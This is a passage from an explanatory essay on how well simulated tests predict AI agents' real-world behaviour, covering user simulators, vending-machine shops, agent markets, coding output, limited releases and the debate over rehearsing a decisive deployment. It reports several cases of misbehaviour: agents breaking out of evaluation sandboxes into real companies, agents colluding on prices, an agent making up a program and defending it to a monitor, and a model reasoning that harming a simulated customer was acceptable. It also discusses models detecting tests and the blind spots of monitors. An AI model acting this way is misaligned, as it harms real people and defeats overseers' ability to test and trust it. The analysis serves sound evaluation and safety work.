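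The participants and the simulated patients had the same scenarios, so the difference must come from what they told the model and what they did with its replies. Scripted patients can be even more helpful to the model than simulated ones. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) points out that a fixed script reveals the decisive facts whether or not the model asks for them. The study therefore also used a simulated patient that answers only the questions it is asked, which removes one unrealistic advantage, although the patient is still a language model.

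The trial has limits. The participants weren't ill, and people may describe real pain differently. The researchers used the models without the standing instructions that chatbot products normally have. All three models date from 2024, and a spokesperson for OpenAI told the *New York Times* that current ChatGPT models are much better at health questions and about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the trial's researchers replies that studies of newer models suggest the same problems remain, but doesn't name the studies.

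A more recent study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), measured other outcomes in 5,960 American adults who were offered chatbots through the Google Health App. Clinicians rated conversations with agents built to prepare people for a doctor's visit as more comprehensive than those with a plain chatbot, and similarly safe. Users of these agents also more often said in a survey that they felt prepared. But they answered immediately after the conversation, so their answers don't show whether the visits went better. The 34.5% therefore remains a result about 2024 models, and only a repeat of that trial would show how far newer models have narrowed the gap.

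### Novices in a laboratory

A second randomised trial, reported by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, tested whether mid-2025 models help novices with physical laboratory work. The 153 participants attempted a series of biology tasks, either with language models or with the internet alone. Models score well on written biology tests, which has raised concern that they could help untrained people gain dangerous skills.

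Four people (5.2%) in the group with language models completed the whole series, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. With so few completions, the trial can't rule out a large effect in either direction. A rough 95% interval for the language-model group's completion rate runs from about a fifth of the internet group's rate to nearly three times that rate.

The group with language models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. In a pooled analysis done after seeing the results, the researchers estimated that the models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that models with high scores on written tests didn't turn novices into competent laboratory workers in mid-2025. It is weak evidence about smaller benefits and doesn't show how much later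 models would help.

### Real people in a customer-service test

τ-bench is a widely used test of customer-service agents, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A language model plays the customer, who might want a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent talks to this customer, follows the company's policies and changes a database, and a program then compares the final database with the correct one. Two teams replaced the simulated customer with people.

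Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in all 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They also ran the same agent with 31 different simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose language models, up to 77.8% of the time. An overseer who relied on the simulator with the highest success rate would expect a failure rate of 22% instead of 36%, an underestimate of about two fifths.

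Simulated customers made the agent's job easier by being more forthcoming and cooperative than real ones. A simulator often opens with a full name, an email address and an order number, while a person might only ask for help with "a return under Sarah". UserLM-8b, a model trained to imitate users, gave 4.8 identifying details per message, compared with 2.6 for people. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. Only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. Simulators also tended to quietly try another approach in situations where people would complain.

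Zhou and colleagues found these habits by searching for words and patterns in all messages, including those sent when the agent had done nothing wrong. The counts therefore show that people complain more, but not exactly how they react to a mistake.

### What the similarity score measures

To summarise these differences, Zhou and colleagues introduce the User-Sim Index, which averages six scores from 0 to 100. Four of them compare how simulators and people behave. If a simulator shows some habit at rate $M$ and people show it at rate $H$, the score for that habit is

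$$100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

GPT-4o's politeness, for example, scores about 48. The fifth part compares how often the agent succeeds with simulators and with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth compares the ratings that simulators and people give the agent after the conversation. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 overall. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

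| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style of writing | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 |
| Information given | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 |
| Asking for clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 |
| Match of success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 |
| Average | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 |

Most of the gap comes from writing style and ratings. The match of success rates matters most to an overseer who wants to predict how often the agent will succeed, and the simulators are much closer to people on that measure. GPT-4o writes very unlike a customer, but the agent's success rates with it were off by 9.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.1 between groups of people. GPT-5.1 has a higher index than GPT-4o, at 73.5, but success rates with it were off by 17.2 points, so choosing the simulator with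 the higher index would have produced a worse forecast.

More capable models weren't reliably better simulators. Zhou and colleagues compared the index with each model's rank in Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies. Higher-ranked models tended to be more lifelike within OpenAI's GPT series, but not reliably in other families. Four models trained to imitate users or human-like behavior did worse than the best general models. UserLM-8b sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

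In a small test on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a prompt telling GPT-5-mini to behave more like a real customer. Some of its habits became more human, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the average error in success rates rose from 18 to 29 points.

What counts as success is also uncertain. When τ-bench marked a conversation as a failure, people rated it successful 70.6% of the time, and when τ-bench marked one as a pass, they rated it a failure or only a partial success 33% of the time. Neither set of ratings is clearly right. Some of τ-bench's tasks have known faults, and the program can't distinguish a botched request from one that the agent correctly refused. But a customer can't see the database, so she may leave satisfied with an order that the agent entered wrongly. An overseer has to decide which kind of success she is forecasting before she can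 tell whether a simulator predicts it.

### Errors that differ between groups of people

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found errors in both directions. They used GPT-4o as the agent and chose 18 retail tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. They set the levels by how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, from 0% to 100%, so the average simulated success rate was 50% by design.

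With American participants the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, close to its overall rate with the simulated customer, because much of the error on different groups of tasks cancelled out. On tasks where it had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, and on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, its rate with people was 39.0%. The average error for each level of success with the simulated customer was 15.1 points.

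Part of the error on the hardest tasks may come from how the researchers chose them. A task that the agent completes 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so even new runs with the simulated customer would probably have produced some successes on these tasks. The selection doesn't easily explain the shortfall on the moderate tasks, although that result comes from only three tasks.

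The study also compared speakers of Standard American English with speakers of African American Vernacular English, a dialect used by many Black Americans, and included participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average error of simulation |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
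| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The difference between the two American dialects remained significant after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences between countries were not statistically significant. Among people aged 55 and over, the difference between the dialects was nearly 19 points, though that group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. A company that tested its agent with simulated customers would therefore get the least accurate forecast for some of the people its agent serves worst.

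Simulated customers can also mislead developers about what to fix. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real people. The agent was to blame for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. Most failures with people came from the user, through misunderstandings or incomplete requests. A developer who studied only simulated conversations would spend more time on the agent's execution and less on helping confused customers.

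Changing only the simulator raised the agent's success rate on all 115 retail tasks from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Using several simulators would reveal this kind of disagreement, but not the politeness and patience they tend to share.

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 by simulated users, on tasks outside customer service such as planning a trip or a meal. People more often worked step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts. The two groups didn't always talk to the same assistant models, which may explain some differences. If a simulated user asks for everything at once, the assistant gets less practice at the later turns where a person would change their mind.

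Simulators are still useful for comparing many agents cheaply. Zhou and colleagues recommend starting with simulated users and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks. If the overseer picks that set at random, she can use the results from people to correct the simulated success rate, as with the robots in the previous section.

The people in the τ-bench studies were playing customers who wanted the agent to succeed, and the company can't assume the sales manager wants that. A simulated sales manager as obliging as the studies' simulated customers would probably agree to $42 too often. Neither study tested a negotiation, so the company can't use their error figures to correct such a forecast.

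### Predicting answers and experimental effects

Language models have done better at predicting people's average answers, especially how those averages change depending on what people read first. In 2024, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. In these experiments, randomly chosen groups might read different versions of a political message and then answer the same questions. The predicted and real effects had a correlation of 0.85. The correlation was 0.90 for studies that hadn't been published when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model wasn't simply remembering results.

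This is evidence that a model can provide useful information about people who aren't available for testing. But GPT-4 tended to overestimate effect sizes. It was also less accurate on a separate set of very large studies, some of which measured what people did in everyday life rather than how they answered a survey.

In 2025, Ziyan Cui, Ning Li and Huaikang Zhou repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with language models in place of human participants. Depending on the model, 73–81% of the main effects appeared again, as did 46–63% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. But when the original study found no effect, the models produced a statistically significant one 68–83% of the time.

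Suppose half of the changes a company is considering would really affect its suppliers. If a model predicts an effect for 77% of the changes that would and 75% of those that wouldn't, only 51% of the predicted effects will be real, hardly better than guessing. The company would have to look at the predicted direction and size, which GPT-4 got largely right in the survey experiments.

Training on records of human behavior can improve these predictions. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur, a language model trained on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data better than specialized psychological models did. Researchers at Zhejiang University later replaced the task instructions with an order to choose option A. Centaur often still chose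 the answer that had been right in the original task, although a person would presumably have picked A. A model that predicts behavior well in familiar experiments can therefore still fail to predict how people respond when the situation changes.

Predicting particular people is harder. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered a long social survey as each person. The model matched about 69% of their answers. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated only about 81% of their own answers, so the model was about 85% as accurate as they were at reproducing them.

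A year later, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues tested similar "digital twins", built from each person's detailed earlier answers, in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The correlation between a twin's answers and the real person's averaged about 0.2. Even the best use of such a forecast would make the typical error only about 2% smaller than guessing the average for everyone. The twins' answers varied less than people's and were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes.

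The two results are less contradictory than they look, because Park and colleagues measured how many answers matched, while a correlation measures how well a model's answers track differences between people. If 80% of people give the same answer to a question, a model can match 80% of them without any information about how they differ, and the correlation would be zero.

In nearly all of these studies, people answered alone, so the studies don't show how well a model would predict outcomes when people copy one another, as they did in the eight music markets, or learn over several months how the agent bargains. A language model might correctly predict that a thousand suppliers will accept a friendly $42 proposal more often than a blunt one, but the digital twin results suggest that it would do little to improve the overseer's guess about which suppliers will accept.

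## Observations of AI systems acting in real markets, workplaces and networks

Some outcomes appear only when an AI agent deals with real people for weeks or months. A few companies have run agents this way, and in the best-documented case the team that did so had first built a simulation of the business.

### A simulated vending machine and a real shop

Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, gave nine language models a simulated vending machine to run. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, and had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and collect the takings. GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' replies, using real information about them from the web. A formula simulated customers' purchases. It started from each product's normal daily sales, adjusted for price, weekday, month, weather and the range of goods on offer, and added random noise. For example, if a drink's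 sales fall by 2% for every 1% increase in price, charging 10% extra cuts sales by 20%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending its five runs with a business worth $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But two of the runs made no gain, so the other three must have averaged about $3,400. Many failures began when the agent assumed on the morning of a delivery that the goods had already come, tried to stock the machine and got an error. In one run, Sonnet then decided that the business had closed, treated the daily fee as theft and tried to report it to the FBI.

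Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost money running a real shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment.

| | Vending-Bench | Project Vend, first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Nine models, not including Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Customers | A formula | Anthropic employees, who could message the agent |
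| Wholesaler | Replies written by GPT-4o | Andon Labs staff |
| Restocking | A second AI agent | Andon Labs staff |
| Runs | Five per model | One |

Customers caused many of the losses. They talked the agent into giving them discount codes and some free items, including a tungsten cube. The cubes had become popular after one employee jokingly requested one, and the agent quoted prices without checking what they cost. The shop's value fell most sharply when it bought many metal cubes and sold them at a loss. Vending-Bench couldn't have produced any of this, because it calculates sales with a demand formula and has no customers who talk to the agent. In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs and built both the simulated and real shops with Axel Backlund, also names conversation with customers as the main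 reason the results differed.

Other mistakes were the agent's own. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. An overseer with access to the weights could have found the first mistake before the shop opened, if she had thought to test such an offer.

The simulation did show one kind of failure in advance. At the end of March, the real agent described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer, and when employees objected it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team, much like the simulated appeal to the FBI. The real agent soon returned to normal, while derailed agents in the simulation rarely did.

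Comparing the two shops cannot give a figure for the sim-to-real gap, because they used different models and tools and sold different goods, and the real one ran only once. The real shop's customers worked for an AI company and enjoyed trying to make the agent misbehave. The real shop was also partly artificial, since the agent's email tool couldn't reach anyone outside the experiment. Still, there is good reason to think the customers caused part of the gap, because some losses can be traced to specific conversations.

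By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with over 500 users and six different models, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). None had made a meaningful profit, although staff regularly stepped in. One agent held a "happy hour" at which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It later put the cost of the goods at about $493,000 and the revenue at $40, then asked Andon Labs for advice and cancelled the orders. An overseer who looked only at the final accounts would not see how much that result depended on the staff and on customers not really expecting to receive a car.

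### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's December 2025 update on *Project Vend* reports much better results. Newer models, first Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, ran the shop, which expanded to New York and London. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records of customers, browse the web for prices and take payment before ordering. It also had to check costs and delivery times before giving a quote, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, the shops lost a lot of money in April and May 2025 and made a profit every week from October.

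Anthropic also appointed a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline, but this probably helped less than the other additions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects that the business may have become profitable in spite of this agent, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared its weaknesses.

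The customers had also changed, as employees were getting bored after months of asking for deals. The improvement therefore came from some mixture of better models, better tools, stricter procedures and easier customers, and a single history doesn't show how much each contributed.

New customers and requests then exposed other weaknesses. The agents were willing to fix a price in advance for a large quantity of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. When Anthropic handed the shop to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, the reporters found ways to get free goods. A month of profit in one office would have been a poor predictor of the agent's performance in that newsroom.

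Andon Labs built some of these lessons into the simulator. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version that lasts a simulated year and includes difficult suppliers and late deliveries. *AutoVend* (2026), a later test with many vending sites, notes that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails, so it also scores separate parts of the work.

### Businesses that can't run twice

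Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that by June 2026 the project had grown into stores and cafés run by AI. In *Vending-Bench*, a conference talk with the same title as the paper, Petersson (2026) describes a café in Stockholm that lost money under Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The café seemed to do better after Andon Labs replaced the model with GPT-5.5, but Gemini had been in charge when newspapers were writing about the opening and sending in unusual customers. To compare the models fairly, Andon Labs would need to open the same café twice, once with each model.

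Andon Labs runs radio stations with AI presenters, and a Gemini presenter once agreed to play a song closely associated with Nazi marches. To test that single decision, the team copied the station's digital environment, including the agent's real history up to the request, and put the request to four models 25 times each. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it, but with only 25 trials each, that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.

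This method makes the agent's decision repeatable, much like replaying ChatGPT conversations. It doesn't include the listeners, so it can't show how many would have switched off. It seems to make the test harder for the agent to recognise. Petersson reports that agents with a real history show far fewer signs of thinking they are in a simulation, at least for the first few turns. Believing they are in a simulation can change what agents do. In a Vending-Bench run, Anthropic's Fable model considered not paying a refund because the customer was simulated and nobody would be hurt.

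### One market run four times

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closer to rerunning a real market. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about which belongings they wanted to sell and what they might buy. Each employee then had a Claude agent with $100 to spend, and for a week the agents advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack without human involvement.

Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel. In Runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In Runs B and C, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only the deals in Run A were real, and participants didn't learn this until they had answered a survey about all four runs. In Run A, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people exchanged the goods in person, including snowboards and ping-pong balls.

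Better agents got better prices. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. One broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was, with the same buyer and seller both times.

The set of items sold varied more between runs. The four runs produced 782 deals, and 161 items sold in at least two of them. If an item could sell only once per run, those 161 items account for at most 644 deals, so at least 138 items sold in only one run. Some of that variation comes from the mixture of models. Comparing the two all-Opus runs would show how much identical markets differ by chance, but Anthropic's report uses the repeats mainly to compare Opus with Haiku.

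Anthropic could repeat the bargaining because every bargainer was a program. If the valve supplier also used an AI agent, the purchasing agent's overseer could in principle run the whole negotiation a thousand times and measure $q$ directly. But she would need the weights of the supplier's agent and its private instructions, including the lowest price it would accept, and the supplier has good reason to keep those secret.

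An overseer who could run both agents would learn the price but not what happened afterwards. One employee's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. People also didn't notice when they had the weaker agent, Haiku. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, they rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05. A forecast of prices from the four runs would therefore help little in predicting how satisfied people would be.

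### From code to software that people use

AI's effect on programming shows a similar gap across many firms and individual developers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who hadn't, before and after adoption. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. Agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

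The increase shrank at each step from writing code to releasing software. MIT Sloan summarises the results as 50% more projects and 30% more releases. More apps also reached popular app stores, but downloads and user reviews didn't rise to match. For agents that work alongside a developer, IT Brew reports 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests (proposals to add changes to a shared program) and 20% more releases.

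Between a commit and a release, somebody has to review the code, test it, fit it into the rest of the program and decide that it is ready. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to these human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. Roughly, this means that a lot more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. The standard formula for output $Y$ with that elasticity, if AI work $A$ and human work $H$ have equal weight, is

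$$Y=\left(\tfrac12A^{-3}+\tfrac12H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Suppose AI work and human work both start at 1, so that output is also 1. If AI work rises by 180%, to 2.8, and human work stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI work would raise it by no more than 26%. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the example shows how a very large gain in one task can produce a much smaller gain at the end of a chain of tasks.

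Downloads also depend on users' limited time for apps, which is even further removed from the model. A new budgeting app may simply take users from an older one. A company could therefore measure exactly how fast its model writes code and still badly misjudge how much useful software will result.

Developers in the study chose when to adopt the tools, so it wasn't an experiment. A developer who adopts a coding agent just as she starts a big project would have made more commits anyway, and matching her with a similar developer may not remove that effect. Popular apps also take time to find their users. For related reasons, *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) finds that public coding activity has risen but doesn't treat this as proof that people have more usable software or that agents caused the rise.

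### When a test reaches real systems

All these deployments were intentional, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that agents had reached real systems during tests that should have been isolated. Anthropic announced in July that its models had breached three organisations in wrongly configured evaluations, the earliest in April. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR published an independent investigation in August.

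A sandbox runs on real computers, and its isolation depends on network settings, passwords and other software that people set up. An overseer who assumes it is separate from the world could be wrong. If she is, the agent's actions have effects that deleting the container won't undo. She has also misunderstood her results, because the agent was responding partly to real systems she hadn't meant to include.

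The risk of an escape grows with the number of tests. If one run in 100,000 escapes by chance, a laboratory that does a million runs should expect about ten escapes. A wrong setting is more dangerous than chance because it can affect every run until someone notices it.

Before putting an agent in a sandbox, engineers can check from inside it that ordinary programs can't reach the outside. They can also keep real passwords out of the sandbox and record its network traffic on a separate machine. These checks cover the routes engineers know about. A more capable agent may find another, so a sandbox that contained an earlier model hasn't been shown to be safe for a more capable one.

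Fable's reasoning about the refund would have been harmless if the customer was simulated. In a sandbox that isn't fully isolated, or in ordinary use, the same reasoning could lead an agent to harm a real person because it has mistaken her for part of a test.

### Limited release as a small sample

Another option is to expose the agent to the real environment gradually. The company could let its purchasing agent deal with 20 of its 1,000 suppliers for a month, with a person approving every order above $500. Each exchange would show how a real supplier responds to this agent. In the worst-case example described earlier, seven fresh runs were more useful than a hundred thousand old records.

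Such a trial is good at finding common problems, including ones nobody has imagined. If the agent offends one supplier in 20, a random sample of 20 suppliers has a 64% chance of including at least one it offends, and a sample of 100 has a more than 99% chance. These figures apply only to random samples, but companies tend to begin with employees, volunteers or trusted customers, and Anthropic's staff were not typical shoppers.

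Somebody also has to notice the problem. Andon Labs' staff read most customer conversations themselves, but the agents' reasoning, tool calls and messages to one another are too much for people to read. The company therefore uses other language models to check short, overlapping stretches of the record for obvious misbehavior, and occasionally gives much longer stretches to a reasoning model.

The short stretches often lack the facts needed to tell whether an agent is being truthful. In one conversation, an agent running on GPT-5 claimed to have a program that filled an Amazon shopping cart. The program did not exist, but when questioned, the agent gave a name and a list of inputs for it. A monitor that saw only the conversation would have had little reason to doubt the claim.

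Some effects won't appear in a small trial even with perfect monitoring. If suppliers take six months to learn that the agent gives in after a third refusal, a one-month trial won't show what happens once they do. Like replay, a small trial will also probably miss rare failures, and OpenAI considers targeted tests better for the severe ones.

A small trial limits harm only if the harm depends on the size of the trial. An agent that deals with only 20 suppliers in a trial could still leak the details of all 1,000 suppliers if it can read the whole supplier file. Publishing a model's weights is an extreme case, since a company can't take back copies that people have already downloaded.

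The trial also covers only the conditions that the company chose. Andon Labs once asked the GPT agent at the Stockholm café to justify its opening hours. The agent checked the records and concluded that the hours were ideal because there had been no sales outside them, although the café had never been open outside them. A company that requires approval for every order above $500 would make the same mistake if it took the absence of bad $5,000 orders as evidence that the approvals are unnecessary.

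It is hard to test what will happen when many companies use the same agent. Suppose a supplier raises its price, and the agent responds by ordering 100 valves from a second supplier, which has 500 in stock. This works every time in a trial at one company. But if ten companies use the agent and the first supplier raises its price for all of them on the same day, the agents try to buy 1,000 valves and half the orders fail, even though each agent does exactly what it did in the trial.

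Agents may also respond to one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines for a simulated year and could exchange emails. They began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it, and Opus 5 ended with the highest average balance, $11,182. Testing one machine in an office could not have revealed these interactions, however long the test lasted. However, the competition was itself a simulation and included no trade association or regulator.

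### Whether the decisive deployment can be rehearsed

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the most important AI deployment can't have a trial run. They say developers can study a failure and try again if it happens before an AI system could overpower humanity, but if a system with the wrong goals fails after that point, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. Developers therefore have to do all their testing before a system has that power, using methods that must still work once it does.

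Records of weaker systems contain no bids for control that could have succeeded, just as reweighting old records can't show the results of actions the old agent never took. A developer might stage an apparent opportunity to seize control in a sandbox, but a capable system could recognise the test and behave well for that reason.

The argument assumes that methods that seem to work on weaker systems are likely to fail on a much stronger one. It also assumes that neither people nor other AI systems could contain or repair such a failure. Someone who rejects the second assumption can accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about testing and still expect a chance to try again after a failure.

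In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano replied to an earlier version of the argument. He accepts that people can't learn by trial and error from a catastrophe that ends their control, but he thinks they can still learn from experiments beforehand. Researchers can look for deception and similar failures in weaker systems and test which remedies work. In a 2025 review of the book, Clara Collier objected that the argument that there is only one attempt depends heavily on a sudden jump in capability.

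This reply holds only if dangerous tendencies appear in systems still too weak to do irreparable harm, and for causes that stronger systems share. Capability must also rise slowly enough for developers to find remedies, and developers must be willing to wait for them. Even with a gradual rise, there will be a first dangerous system, but it will be similar to the one before it.

How much an overseer can learn from the clean record of earlier systems depends largely on how often a badly intentioned system would reveal itself. Suppose she thinks a line of models is equally likely to have acceptable goals or to be waiting for a chance to act on bad ones, and five generations pass without an incident. If a waiting model would slip visibly in 30% of generations, independently each time, a line of waiting models would have a 17% chance (0.7 to the fifth power) of producing five clean generations.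 Her probability that the models are waiting therefore falls from 50% to about 14%. If a waiting model would slip in only 1% of generations, her probability falls only to just under 49%.

Models in 2026 break rules in ways that developers can observe, such as fixing prices in a simulated market or breaking into another company's systems. This supports Christiano in one way, because developers can study these failures now. Yudkowsky and Soares would worry that when a developer trains away every failure she can see, she may not have removed the cause, and failures she can't see may remain.

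Skills don't always carry over from one version of a model to the next. Petersson's team expected Claude Opus 4.8 to run a simulated vending machine better than Opus 4.7. It did much worse, and the team at first suspected that its benchmark was broken. Petersson thinks Opus 4.8 did worse because Anthropic had dropped a part of the training meant to teach business skills. This was a small change, and Anthropic held the weights of both models.
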